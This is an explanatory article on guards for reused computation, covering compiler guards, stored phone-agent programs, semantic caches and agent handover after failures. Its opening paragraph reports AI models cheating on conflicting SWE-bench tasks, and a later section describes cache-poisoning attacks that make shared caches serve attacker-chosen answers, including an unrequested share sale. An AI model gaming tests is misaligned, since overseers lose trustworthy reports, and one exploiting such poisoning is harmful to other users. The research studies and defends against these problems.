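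The most direct way to expose the conflict is to let the model report it. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human intervention, cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

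## Checking recorded conditions before and during a run

The leap-year function had no guard because its tests didn't require one. The compiler torch.compile, by contrast, records the conditions it relies on as it compiles and checks them before each run. It is part of PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building neural networks, so here an AI system literally runs on speculatively compiled code.

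### Guards on a neural network

Neural networks compute with tensors, which are arrays of numbers. When a program first calls a function, PyTorch's torch.compile traces the tensor operations the function performs on the actual inputs and turns them into a faster, fixed version called a graph. According to PyTorch's documentation, the compiler makes assumptions during tracing and generates guards, which are checks on those assumptions that determine whether a later call can reuse the graph.

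Jain (2025), in *Inside torch.compile Guards*, works through a function that normalizes a tensor `x` and adds two numbers stored elsewhere in the program, 2 and 5. The graph contains both numbers as constants. In simplified form, its guards include these:

```
x holds 32-bit floating-point numbers, in the CPU's memory
x has size 4 by 8
pair.a == 2
pair.b == 5
norm.eps == 0.00001
```

The last value is a small constant in the normalization formula. Checking the full list takes 27 microseconds.

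Now the program passes in a tensor of size 8 by 8. The size guard fails because the tensor has 8 rows instead of 4, so torch.compile traces the function again and stores a second graph with its own guards. On later calls, it checks the stored graphs in order and runs the first one whose guards all pass. By default, it stops compiling a function after eight recompilations and runs the ordinary Python code, although, according to PyTorch's documentation, it still reuses an old graph if the guards pass. Because these guards run before the graph starts, a failure leaves no half-finished computation to reconstruct, unlike a failed guard in the middle of `total`.

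The constants 2 and 5 each have a guard, unlike the `- 40 minutes` in the alarm script. If a value changes on every call, its guard fails every time, so Jain advises passing the value in as a tensor to make it an input.

torch.compile guards `norm.eps` even though few programs change it after building a network. Its policy is to guard every specialization that a user could invalidate, because an unnecessary recompilation is much easier to diagnose than a silent error. However, the guards added about 0.9 milliseconds to each call in a deeply nested test model, and the graphics processor has to wait while they run.

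Developers can therefore use options with "unsafe" in their names to drop guards. One option keeps only the guards that tell the existing graphs apart, which is enough to choose among the graphs but not to establish that any of them applies. The test model had a single graph, so this option removed every guard except the one on the input tensor, and the overhead fell to almost nothing. If someone then changes `norm.eps`, the old graph keeps running with the old value and can return wrong numbers without raising an error.

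Guarding everything still depends on getting each guard right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 116 bugs that made compiled models return wrong results without warning in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*. In five, the compiler wrongly reused a stored graph, mostly because a guard condition was incorrect. In another 18, the compiler traced the program incorrectly, and checking that the original conditions still hold doesn't help if the graph was wrong from the start. Most of the others arose later, when the compiler optimized operations or managed memory.

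Incorrect guards thus account for at most about 4% of this sample. The researchers studied only bugs that had been reported and fixed, so the sample may underrepresent the bugs that are hardest to notice. Five existing testing tools together found about a third of the bugs in the benchmark, but none of those involving graph reuse or tracing.

### A stored program for adding a contact

The tracer in torch.compile can inspect the Python values that a graph depends on. An agent that operates a phone by reading the screen and tapping cannot inspect the apps' internal values, so a program made from its work can check only what the phone displays.

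*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns a successful run into a program, which is a list of states and actions. Each state except the last specifies something that must be on the screen before the next action. In one run, the agent added a contact called Emilia Gonzalez. The system replaced her first name, last name and number with parameters so that the program can add other people.

| State | What the screen must show | Next action |
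|---|---|---|
| Contacts app open | The button for a new contact | Tap it |
| Form open | A field marked "First name" | Type the first name |
| First name entered | A field marked "Last name" | Type the last name |
| Last name entered | A field marked "Phone" | Type the number |
| Phone entered | The word "Mobile" | Tap it |
| Phone type selected | A "Save" button | Tap it |
| Contact saved | No particular element | Finish |

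Suppose a user asks to add a contact called Sam Ortiz with the number 555-0142. PreAct finds and taps the button for a new contact. It waits up to three seconds for the "First name" field, types "Sam", finds the "Last name" field, types "Ortiz", and continues until it taps "Save". No step needs a call to a language model. On website tasks, such replays ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent.

On another day, tapping the first button opens a dialog for choosing which account should store new contacts. The "First name" field doesn't appear within three seconds, so the check fails before PreAct types anything. The full agent takes over with the dialog still open, chooses an account and adds the contact. PreAct then compiles the agent's run and keeps the new program if it passes a test. A recorded macro without checks would have kept typing and tapping while the dialog was open.

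The checks test less than the state names suggest. The check for "First name entered" tests only whether the "Last name" field is present. If the form shows both fields together, as contact forms usually do, the check passes even when the first name is blank. The check for the last state tests nothing about the contact. Li observed this failure in a contact program that filled in the form and tapped "Save". A stale field had left the name empty, so the program created no contact, but every check passed and it reported success.

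To measure what the checks contribute, Li removed them and ran the programs as plain scripts on 15 phone tasks. The scripts solved 10.6 tasks on average over five repetitions, and the programs with checks solved 11.67 over three. In the only three repetitions that are directly comparable, the programs with checks solved 12, 12 and 11 tasks, and the scripts solved 11, 12 and 10, a difference of two tasks in 45 attempts. Li's reported p-value of 0.125 counts the tie as a win for the checks. Without the tie, it is 0.25, so the difference could easily be chance.

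Li points out that the checks help only when the screen differs from what the program expects, which rarely happened in these short tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many unexpected screens the checks would catch. Inserting dialogs would test this better, but Li doesn't report doing so.

Another experiment in the same paper tested a few hand-written rules, such as double-tapping a field before typing. When repeating the 15 tasks, the system solved an average of 11.0 with the rules and 10.6 without them. On first attempts, it averaged 10.2 with or without them. These rules are separate from the screen checks, so their lack of effect is not evidence against checking the screen.

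### Checking a plan before it runs

PreAct detects a problem only when it reaches the relevant screen, after earlier actions have taken effect. Some mistakes are visible in the plan itself. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for these before acting on a website. For each request, a language model writes a new program using stored tools, such as a tool that lists restaurants. Every tool has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which should hold afterwards.

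Let *s* be the set of facts that the planner expects to hold at some point in the program. For each tool *t*, it does two things:

1. It requires pre(*t*) ⊆ *s*, so that every fact the tool needs is among the expected facts.
2. It updates *s* with post(*t*).

Suppose a user asks how many reviews the first restaurant on a delivery site has. The plan uses three tools, two of which start from the home page in this example:

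| Tool | Page it needs | Page the planner expects | Page afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_all_stores` | Home | Home | Home |
| `goto_store` | Home | Home | Store |
| `get_store_details` | Store | Store | Store |

Every requirement holds, so the plan passes. If the program left out `goto_store`, the last tool would require a store page while the expected page was still the home page, and the planner would reject the program without opening the site. A model made this mistake in one of the experiments.

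If the user asks about five restaurants, the program repeats the last two calls. The second repetition starts on a store page, but `goto_store` needs the home page, so the program must first return there. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) repairs gaps like this one using a map of a website's pages and actions. It searches the map for a route between the two pages and inserts the missing steps, including any needed between repetitions.

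The conditions also help the model write a better plan, because its prompt includes them. Across the models that Winston and colleagues tested, declaring conditions cut the share of plans that failed from 80% to 43%. Mistakes in the order of the tools, which are the kind the conditions describe, made up 59% of failures without the conditions and 25% with them. Multiplying these rates shows that ordering mistakes fell from about 47% of all plans to 11%, while other failures stayed at 32% to 33%.

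For just the three models used in the full tests of the system, the share of valid plans rose from 77.1% to 90.6%. A valid plan fits the declared conditions and data types, but it may still do something the user didn't ask for. In the full tests, which covered 37 tasks on five websites, the system succeeded in 90% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. An ordinary agent with stored tools but no declared conditions succeeded in 81% to 88%. The two systems also plan differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the conditions alone.

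The planner's check is reliable only if the declarations are accurate. A language model writes the tools and their conditions from recorded runs, so it has to infer each postcondition from limited evidence, just as a trace compiler must infer what a script needs. A declared postcondition may also become false if the website changes.

Tools can test their conditions again at run time. For `add_to_cart`, the first test checks for the words "Full Menu" on the page, and the second checks whether the tool reported success. If a redesign breaks a tool and one of its tests fails, the system makes a new plan without that tool. But the first test could also raise a false alarm if the site changed its heading to "Menu" while everything else still worked.

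The declared conditions for `add_to_cart` require only that the browser be on a store page before and after the call. They do not cover the contents of the cart. The tool chooses a dish by approximate name matching, so it could add the wrong one, report success and pass every check.

### Unwritten conditions and untestable ones

Checking for the "Save" button in the contact program has the same weakness. If the button is present, PreAct can tap it, but the form may not contain the right person's number, and the user may no longer want the contact. The number would be easy to check if someone had thought of it, but nothing the phone can display would show whether the user still wants the contact.

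| Condition for adding the contact correctly | Does the stored program check it? | Could a cheap check test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The "Save" button is on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| The phone field contains the number from the request | No | Yes, by comparing the text |
| The contact exists after saving | No | Yes, by searching the contacts |
| The number really belongs to Sam | No | No, unless another record has it |
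| The user still wants the contact | No | No, other than by asking |

Adding the second and third checks would turn some false passes into ordinary failures that the agent could handle, provided the checks test the right thing. Comparing the phone field with the number PreAct meant to type would catch a typing error. But if a model had extracted the wrong number from the request, the check would still pass, because the field would match that wrong number.

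Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* that the check before each action can catch any failure of the previous one, because the program's author wrote each action on the assumption that the previous one had worked. This requires the next check to test what the previous action changed, and looking for a "Last name" field doesn't test whether the first name is there. The final action needs its own check because no action follows it. In PreAct's contact program, that action is the tap on "Save", and nothing checks its result.

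Suh and colleagues try to cover unwritten conditions by having a model judge, before every action that changes something, whether the action should run now. The model receives the task, the line of code, an explanation of the step, the current screen and the list of earlier actions. For example, a cookie notice may cover a web form and intercept a click meant for the email field. The model can detect the notice from the screen even if whoever wrote the click never thought of it.

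To test this, the researchers started correct programs from altered screens, which produced 24 actions that the model should have stopped. One model let 17 through and a second let 6 through, though 24 actions are too few to give more than rough rates. The second model also interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of runs that would have succeeded, depending on the set of programs, while the first never interrupted more than 8.4%. Neither model is nearly as exact as a guard on a tensor's size. Each check took about 1.5 seconds, more than 50,000 times as long as the whole list of guards in Jain's example.

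The experiment also showed that compiled programs record little about their purpose. In one set of programs, 99.9% of the actions that needed checking had no comment explaining them, so the checking model would have received only a restatement such as "press ctrl+q". Closing the application looks like a mistake without an explanation that a later step requires it. Before measuring the error rates, the researchers had another model read each program and add the reasons. These reasons were guesses made after the fact, and a wrong guess could make a wrong action look justified.

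Checking the screen doesn't help when an action never appears there. Suh and colleagues say that such actions, like sending an email through a direct connection to the mail service, need a separate safeguard. The alarm script needs one too, because it changes the alarms through tool calls.

Checking every page and button accurately would still leave many mistakes. After Zhong, Faisal and colleagues refined their map of the websites, their system completed 91.2% of 655 tasks. None of the remaining failures came from a broken reference to a button or field. About 23 involved ambiguous requests, and about 22 depended on search results that the program's author could not have seen in advance.

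When a user has just asked for a new contact, the request is good evidence that the user wants it. A program that works through last week's requests has only old evidence, and it can't use the contact form to check whether those requests are still current. If Sam has changed numbers since then, the form will still accept the old one.

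## Judging by similarity whether a new request fits

PreAct's contact program can check the screen for a "Save" button, but the system must first decide whether a new request calls for that program. It could compare the request with earlier ones, as in *TraceCompiler*'s untested design. Researchers have studied this method most closely in semantic caches, which reuse whole answers.

### From a sentence to a score

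Suppose a chatbot has already answered "Which city is Canada's capital?" and somebody now asks "What is the capital of Canada?", an example that Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) use in *vCache*. A semantic cache handles the second request in four steps:

1. A small neural network, called an embedding model, turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as *TraceCompiler* does when it groups traces.
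2. The cache finds the stored request with the closest list.
3. It computes a similarity score for the two lists, with 1 as the maximum.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, the cache returns the stored answer (a hit). Otherwise, it calls the language model and stores the new answer.

The score depends heavily on what a sentence is about. "Add this song to my playlist" and "Remove this song from my playlist" have the same topic and most of the same words, but they need opposite actions. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of one customer asking how to pause a subscription and another asking how to cancel one.

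Two requests can even have identical wording. If a manager asks "How many alarms went off last week?" on March 2 and again on March 9, the score is 1, but the two questions are about different weeks. No threshold can separate them, because they differ in the state *s* and the cache compares only the text of *r*.

Xin and Abouelseoud measured errors at several thresholds on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches. The benchmark sorts requests into groups that should share an answer, and a hit counts as wrong if the two requests come from different groups.

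| Requests | Threshold | Answered from the cache | Answered wrongly from the cache | Wrong share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

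On the chatbot prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of hits but didn't make the remaining ones more reliable. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar problem in 45,000 classification prompts, where the scores of right and wrong matches largely overlapped and the best threshold varied widely from one stored request to another.

The error rates in the table are probably too high, because the benchmark often puts two versions of the same question into different groups. Xin and Abouelseoud used one annotator's blind judgments and a model's classifications to estimate how many of the supposed errors were acceptable. At scores of 0.97 or above, they estimate 82% were acceptable on the chatbot prompts and 88% on the web searches. Some of these errors paired texts that differed only in word order. At lower scores, the annotator accepted 12% of the supposed errors on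 the chatbot prompts and 40% on the web searches.

### A minimum share of wrong hits

Some errors are unavoidable if the cache answers too many requests. Suppose the cache would retrieve a right answer for only 30% of requests but serves 40% of them. Out of 100 requests, it serves 40, and at most 30 of those answers can be right. At least 10 are therefore wrong, which is 25% of the hits. In general, if *a* is the share of requests for which the retrieved answer would be right, and *h* is the hit rate, then

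wrong share of hits ≥ 1 − *a*/*h*.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* for a single stored answer, where *h* is the probability that a request matches that answer and *a* is the probability that the answer is right for a request, whether or not the request matches. To apply the formula to a whole cache, we have to count a request as answerable only if the answer the cache would retrieve is right for it. Xin and Abouelseoud found that, among web searches whose nearest match was wrong and scored between 0.80 and 0.97, 19% had a usable right match among the next four. Counting those searches as answerable would increase *a*, so the formula would still be true but would give a lower minimum.

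For web searches, we can estimate the minimum share of hits that are wrong. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) reports that about 30% of the queries in a large sample from the same benchmark had no counterpart in the sample. The cache can therefore answer at most about 70% of queries correctly, so at a hit rate of 85.6%, at least 18% of hits must be wrong. By the benchmark's labels, the actual share was 40%.

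Zhang, Liu and colleagues present the formula as a formal statement of the conflict between hit rate and security. But the proof doesn't rely on similarity, so it applies to any guard that lets *S* run on more requests than *D* contains. If the hit rate is below *a*, the formula can hold whether all the hits are right or all are wrong.

### An error budget for each request

An operator can't tell from a fixed threshold how many errors to expect. vCache lets the operator choose a maximum error rate δ, such as 1%, and learns a separate rule for each stored request.

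Let *p* be the probability that a stored answer is right at a given similarity score, and let *e* be the probability that vCache calls the model anyway. A call always gives the right answer by definition, so the total probability of a right answer is *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives

*e* ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − *p*).

If vCache is allowed a 1% error rate and a stored answer is 95% likely to be right, it has to call the model at least 80% of the time. If the answer is 98% likely to be right, it has to call the model at least half the time, and at 99% or more it can always use the cache.

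vCache estimates *p* from its calls to the model. Each call shows whether the nearest stored answer would have been right, giving one labelled example for that stored request. vCache fits an S-shaped curve to these examples, relating similarity to the chance that the stored answer is right, then uses a pessimistic version of the curve to allow for the small sample. On chatbot prompts, Schroeder and colleagues report up to 12.5 times as many hits as fixed thresholds gave, and error rates up to 26 times lower.

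The budget counts a stored answer as right if it matches the answer the model would give now, even if that answer is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a version of vCache with models that answered only 8% to 38% of questions correctly. When checked against the true answers, 62% to 92% of the cache's hits were wrong, because the cache repeated the models' own mistakes.

The budget also covers all requests, including those that the model answers. With a 1% budget on questions from Quora, Xin and Abouelseoud's version of vCache used stored answers for only 0.12% of requests. About three quarters of those stored answers were wrong by the benchmark's imperfect labels, but wrong answers went to only 0.09% of all requests, well within the budget.

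Finally, *p* depends only on the stored request and the score. Suppose 99 of 100 requests scoring 0.98 against "Add this song to my playlist" are rewordings of it, and the other asks to remove the song. vCache may then serve all 100 from the cache. The error rate is 1%, but every removal request with that score gets the wrong answer.

### When requests stop resembling earlier ones

The proof behind vCache assumes that the S-shaped curve describes the true probabilities and that requests are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may not hold if either assumption fails.

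In the playlist example, suppose half the requests at that score are now to remove the song, perhaps because the app has added a song that people dislike. The error rate at that score rises from 1% to 50%. vCache may not detect the change, because it gets new labels only by calling the model, and it stops calling it at that score once *p* is high enough. *AUTO* had the same problem after a false pass.

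Cui and colleagues tested caches on streams of requests in random order and on streams that changed over time. One method set a single threshold using the first 10% of the stream and kept it. When the requests were sorted by subject, its error rate was up to 18 times the error limit. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 of 15 combinations of stream and limit, and exceeded it by 43% in the other, which also used the sorted stream.

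On the randomly ordered streams, vCache had the opposite problem and used only 12% to 55% of its budget. It can't serve a stored answer until it has four labels for that stored request, and 33% to 64% of its decisions involved stored requests with fewer than four.

Cui and colleagues designed a cache called Surplus to use more of the budget. It groups rewordings of the same question, so a label for one counts as evidence for the others. It gives each new request a risk score and uses the scores to sort requests into 48 bins. Every 100 decisions, it estimates how many errors each bin would add, then opens bins from safest to riskiest until the estimated total approaches the budget. Only requests in open bins use the cache.

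Surplus also audits a random fraction φ of the requests in open bins by sending them to the model and checking whether the cache would have been wrong. If *A* of the audited answers would have been wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers already served is *A*(1 − φ)/φ. If φ is 10%, each error found in an audit represents an estimated nine wrong answers served to users. Surplus closes bins if the estimated errors exceed the budget.

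This estimate is right on average for any order of requests, provided the audits are random. This does not guarantee an error rate below δ, because a single estimate can be too low and Surplus can act only after some errors have occurred. The evidence that Surplus stays within budget comes from tests, where it did so in all 15 combinations and its highest error rate was 84% of the budget.

| Stream, with a 1% error budget | Hit rate with vCache | Hit rate with Surplus |
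|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 25.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Classification prompts sorted by subject | 38.9% | 36.4% |
| Mixture of web searches and chatbot prompts | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The figures for vCache depend on how researchers run it. With the same 1% budget, Xin and Abouelseoud got a hit rate of only 1.2% on chatbot prompts. One likely reason is that they stored every request, which spreads the labels over many entries. The published algorithm doesn't store a new request if an existing answer fits it.

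Both budgets are only as strict as the labels. Cui and colleagues found the benchmark's labels for web searches more lenient than human reviewers, whereas Xin and Abouelseoud found them too strict at high scores. So a 1% error rate in these tests doesn't mean that 1% of users would receive an unsuitable answer.

### A second check before serving

Another approach uses similarity to find a candidate and has a second model, called a verifier, decide whether the stored answer fits the new request. Xin and Abouelseoud served stored answers directly at similarity scores of 0.97 or above and called the main model at scores below a lower limit, which they varied from 0.80 to 0.95. The verifier decided for scores in between.

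With a perfect verifier, the hit rate rose by up to 21 percentage points on chatbot prompts and 28 on web searches, at the same error rate as a fixed threshold. An ordinary verifier, trained to match web searches with relevant passages, gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on the chatbot prompts. On the web searches, it was worse than a fixed threshold in five of six tests and tied in the other. In the middle range of scores, the verifier was worse than similarity itself at picking out correct matches.

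After training on labelled matches from each kind of request, the verifier did better than a fixed threshold in all 18 tests, though by at most 6.9 points. A larger ready-made verifier made little difference. The original verifier took about 33 milliseconds per check, which is short compared with most calls to a language model.

The researchers also tried separating requests by their main verb, so that "add" could never match "remove". This filtered out many easy mistakes but left pairs such as "convert audio to video" and "convert video to audio". The verifier was no better at judging the remaining pairs, and on the chatbot prompts it was clearly worse.

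Changes over time affect the verifier too. In several years of customer messages to Comcast on Twitter, only 1.0% of the middle-range matches were reusable in the period used for training, but 5.2% were later. The verifier scored a reusable match above an unusable one 86% of the time before training but only 68% after, and cleaner labels didn't help. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the change partway through the later period. It raised no false alarm on messages to Amazon, where the share of reusable matches was steady and training had helped.

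### When the right answer changes

Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) studied requests about industrial equipment in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*. Some of the answers change over time, such as the status of a work order. Their system therefore sorts requests by how they depend on time before it searches the cache:

- A request about the current state of something skips the cache.
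- A request that doesn't depend on time can use any suitable stored answer.
- A relative expression such as "last week" becomes a pair of dates.
- A request about particular dates can match only an answer for a compatible period.

On March 9, "last week" means March 2–8, so the answer from March 2, which covered February 23 to March 1, no longer fits the request.

The researchers tested the system on 80 reworded requests, 48 of which had a suitable answer in the cache. It served 36 answers from the cache, 27 of them right and 9 wrong, and missed the suitable answer for the other 21 requests that had one. Cached answers arrived about 32 times faster than the unoptimized agent's. A quarter of the hits were wrong, although the minimum derived earlier is zero in this case, because the hit rate (45%) was lower than the share of requests the cache could have answered (60%).

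Most of the mistakes came from changed details. For example, asking which faults a sensor on Chiller 6 can detect closely resembles asking the same about Chiller 9, but the answers are completely different. The test counted a hit as right if the new request reworded a stored one, so it doesn't show how many outdated answers the sorting by time prevented.

*Many Steps into One* does count outdated answers. When the researchers removed vCache's allowance for small samples, the hit rate rose to about 85%, and the cache gave 100 to 536 outdated answers per 10,000. They also tried a cache that stored only verified answers, matched only exact repeats and discarded answers when notified of a change. It gave almost no outdated answers, but it could answer only 13% of questions in one step. Like the watchpoints in JavaScriptCore, such notices work only if someone reports every change that matters.

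The right answer also depends on the earlier conversation. For example, the answer to "How much is the second one?" depends on what the user was just looking at. According to *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026), a stored answer can become invalid when the conversation, the retrieved evidence or the source versions change, even if the question stays similar. A cache could compare all of these as well, but then fewer requests would match.

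### Requests written to match

An attacker can choose requests to cause errors. If several users share a cache, the attacker can write a request that gets a harmful answer from the model but scores as similar to a question someone else is likely to ask. The cache stores that answer and later returns it to the other person, so the attacker doesn't need access to the stored data.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on 50 ordinary questions, which matched the attackers' entries in 83% to 87% of cases, depending on the method. On commercial caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the rate was 78% to 88%. In a test of agents that reuse the results of tool calls, a similar attack reduced the share of correct answers from 87% to 3%. In another demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the agent reused a stored response that ordered the sale of 5,000 shares.

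Raising the threshold lowered the attack's success rate only gradually. Adding a secret string to every request before computing its score lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache prevents attacks on other users, but then users can't benefit from each other's answers.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the answer as well as the request. When the cache finds a match, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the cache compares them with the start of the stored answer. In tests of four attacks, the share of harmful entries that matched fell from 80–97% to 0–14%, while 93% of legitimate hits remained. Filters that look for unnatural text did much worse. A model that judged whether requests were malicious stopped nearly all of one attack but let through 87% of another.

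This check is harder to fool because the attacker has less control over the model's answer than over the request. But the guarantee applies only to harmful answers that differ in meaning from the genuine one and show the difference near the start. An attack that put the harmful part later succeeded in 17% of attempts.

### An exact test of the wrong condition

A similarity guard can test whether a score is at least 0.97 as exactly as the type guard in `total` tests whether `a` is an integer. But passing the type check helps guarantee a right result because of how JavaScript is defined, and nothing similar guarantees a right answer when the score is at least 0.97.

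A chatbot's developers have to estimate from examples when two requests can share an answer. A better verifier improves the estimate, but someone still has to decide which examples are right.

Some requests have enough structure to allow a stricter test. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to buy a USB-C cable from Amazon. An ordinary semantic cache returned the stored response for AAA batteries. The paper's system finds a group of similar earlier requests, then checks whether the new one fits an exact pattern, roughly "buy [item] from Amazon". If it does, a small program puts the new item into the response. Otherwise, the language model handles the request.

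This system had a hit rate of 83% on a set of shopping requests. The pattern prevents the cable request from returning batteries, but a model wrote the pattern from a few examples and may have made it too broad. For example, "Buy the cheaper one from Amazon" could fit the pattern and make the agent search for "the cheaper one".

Many requests arguably don't need an exact guard, because an occasional mistake does little harm. Chakraborty and colleagues limit their system to reversible actions, such as putting an item in a shopping cart. The rule in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) is to use a stored answer only if its estimated chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of a mistake, is lower than the cost of calling the model. The same trade-off gave the alarm script its limit of one error in 6,500. If a call costs one cent and a mistake costs only 50 cents,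 the limit rises to 2%.

A loose limit is also much easier to verify. If an operator checks *n* randomly chosen hits and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Verifying a limit of 2% therefore takes 150 checks, but verifying a limit of one in 6,500 takes about 19,500, and the requests have to stay much the same while the checks are done.

A bounded error rate can be good enough for reversible, low-stakes requests, as long as somebody notices the mistakes. A shopper will probably notice unwanted batteries in the cart, but a technician who asks about Chiller 9 and gets a plausible list of faults for Chiller 6 may not notice the error.

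## Returning control to the general agent partway through a task

If a guard fails before a script has done anything, the agent can start from the user's request. A guard that fails later leaves the agent with a half-finished job. PreAct's contact program may stop with the form partly filled in, and a script that books hotel rooms may stop after charging the guest.

### What the agent needs to take over

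The agent has to know the current state of the outside world, what the script has already done and why, and how much of the user's goal remains. When `total` deoptimized, the state map and the bytecode supplied all the equivalent information, but an agent has to piece it together from several places.

| To continue, the general system needs | A compiler gets it from | An agent gets it from |
|---|---|---|
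| The next step | The position stored with the failed guard | Its own judgment, based on the request and the record so far |
| Values computed so far | The state map | The script's variables, if the system passes them on |
| The state of everything else | Memory that fast and general code share | The screen or new tool calls, which may not show everything |
| Effects that it must not repeat | No record, because the compiler never resumes before a completed effect | A log of the script's calls and their results |
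| The reasons for earlier steps | No record, because the bytecode fixes what comes next | Comments in the script or the original trace, which concerned another request |

Unlike fast and general code, a script and an agent share no list of steps, so the state "Phone entered" in the contact program doesn't correspond to any point in the agent's work. The agent instead decides what to do from what it finds, and a half-filled form usually makes the next step obvious. But this flexibility can hide gaps in the handover, because an agent that lacks a fact may guess and carry on. A wrong entry in a state map, by comparison, is a bug with a definite right answer, and an engine's developers can test for it.

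When a check fails in PreAct, the full agent receives the goal, the live phone and the result of the partial replay, and continues from the current screen. From the screen, the agent can recover anything the phone displays, such as an open dialog, the text in each field or the absence of a contact from the list, but not the history. If the first-name field contains "Sam", the screen doesn't show whether the program typed it or an earlier attempt left it there. If the program sent something through a connection that leaves no mark on the phone, the agent can't tell from the screen that it was sent.

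The replay's result fills some of these gaps, but it is only as reliable as the program's checks. For example, the check for "First name entered" can pass when the name is blank. PreAct also calls the agent when a replay reports success after covering half the program or less. The task may already be complete by then, and an agent that doesn't notice could repeat it.

Li doesn't measure the handover separately. In one repeat run on a phone, 8 of 13 tasks used a stored program, but that figure combines full replays with tasks that the agent finished. The evidence for having the agent start afresh is clearer. On 12 tasks that involved looking up answers on a shop's administration site, the system solved an average of 2.0 on repeat runs. The average rose to 6.25 when the system called the agent whenever it had no stored program to use. Those tasks only required reading information, so starting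 again could do no harm.

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies a handover in more detail. In its system, SpecAgent, a small model does most of the work and a large one reviews it. If the large model rejects a step, the system deletes that step and everything after it, because later steps may depend on the mistake. The large model often writes the corrected tool call as part of its verdict. If it doesn't, the system calls it again for one step, with the original task, the accepted steps, their real results and a short note on what went wrong. Its instructions are to check the note against the results and to trust the results if they conflict. The handover thus keeps evidence separate from interpretation, unlike a log that contains only "payment step done".

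Even this handover seems to lower the success rate. On customer-service tasks for a shop, SpecAgent succeeded in 87.7% of runs, but in only 82.5% when every rejection required a separate call. In that call, the same model read much the same history, but with a note in place of its own fresh review. There were few enough tasks that chance could explain part of the difference.

### A charge without a booking

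Suppose a script books a hotel room for $180:

```
1   room = find_room(hotel, dates)
2   payment = charge(card, 180)
3   guard: the booking form is as expected
4   book(room, payment)
```

After the charge goes through, the guard fails because the hotel has added a question about the guest's arrival time. The outcome depends on how the agent takes over and whether the room is still free.

| Response | If the room is still free | If somebody else has taken it |
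|---|---|---|
| Restart from line 1 | One room, two charges, $360 in total | No room, and the first $180 is still missing |
| Resume from the screen alone | Right if the page shows the payment, otherwise perhaps a second charge | No room, and the agent may not know that it owes the guest a refund |
| Resume with a record of the payment | One room for $180 | No room, but the agent knows which payment to refund |
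| Compensate with a refund, then stop | No room, and the money comes back later | No room, and the money comes back later |

Resuming with a record is clearly best while the room is free, since the agent only has to answer the new question. Compensation would then give up a booking that could have succeeded, but it is the only good response once the room is gone. The agent can choose sensibly between them only if it knows that the payment exists and has its identifying number. A person who takes over the case needs the same information.

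The record can be uncertain. If the connection drops during line 2, the script can't determine whether the payment service received the charge. The script should therefore log that it is about to call the service, so that the agent can check whether the charge went through. Many payment services also accept an idempotency key, a unique code that the script sends with a charge. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of charging the card a second time.

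This works for an ordinary program, which sends exactly the same request when it retries. But Ding and colleagues point out that an agent restored to an earlier state tends to write slightly different requests, so outside services treat them as new. If the agent makes up a new key, or the system computes the key from wording that has changed, the guest pays twice. A restored agent may also reuse a permission it has already used, such as the guest's approval of a single charge. The remedy is to record each irreversible call with its result, and to return that result if the agent tries to make the call again.

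Few systems can undo anything. Of the 435 works on agents' memory and stored state that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving state and only 27 offer any form of rollback. Even the 27 combine three different abilities:

- Internal-state rollback restores what the agent has stored. In the example, it could delete the note that the guest has paid.
- Workflow rollback compensates for the finished parts of an incomplete task, for instance by releasing a room that the script had reserved.
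- External-effect rollback reverses something that has already happened outside, such as the charge.

Ding and colleagues think the total is probably too low for rolling back internal state, the easiest kind of rollback, and almost certainly too high for external effects. Confusing the kinds is also dangerous. If an agent restores its memory to a point before line 2 without refunding the charge, it loses its record of a payment that still exists and will probably pay again, so partial rollback is worse here than none.

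Common tests don't reveal the problem. AppWorld, which supplied the alarm and payment tasks, checks whether an agent's actions were correct but doesn't test whether the agent could have traced and reversed a wrong one.

### Running guesses early

To save time, some researchers build systems that guess what an agent will do next and start doing it before the agent has decided, deliberately creating half-finished work. Every such system needs a rule for what may run before anyone has confirmed the guess, and a stored script needs the same rule for what it may do before its last guard.

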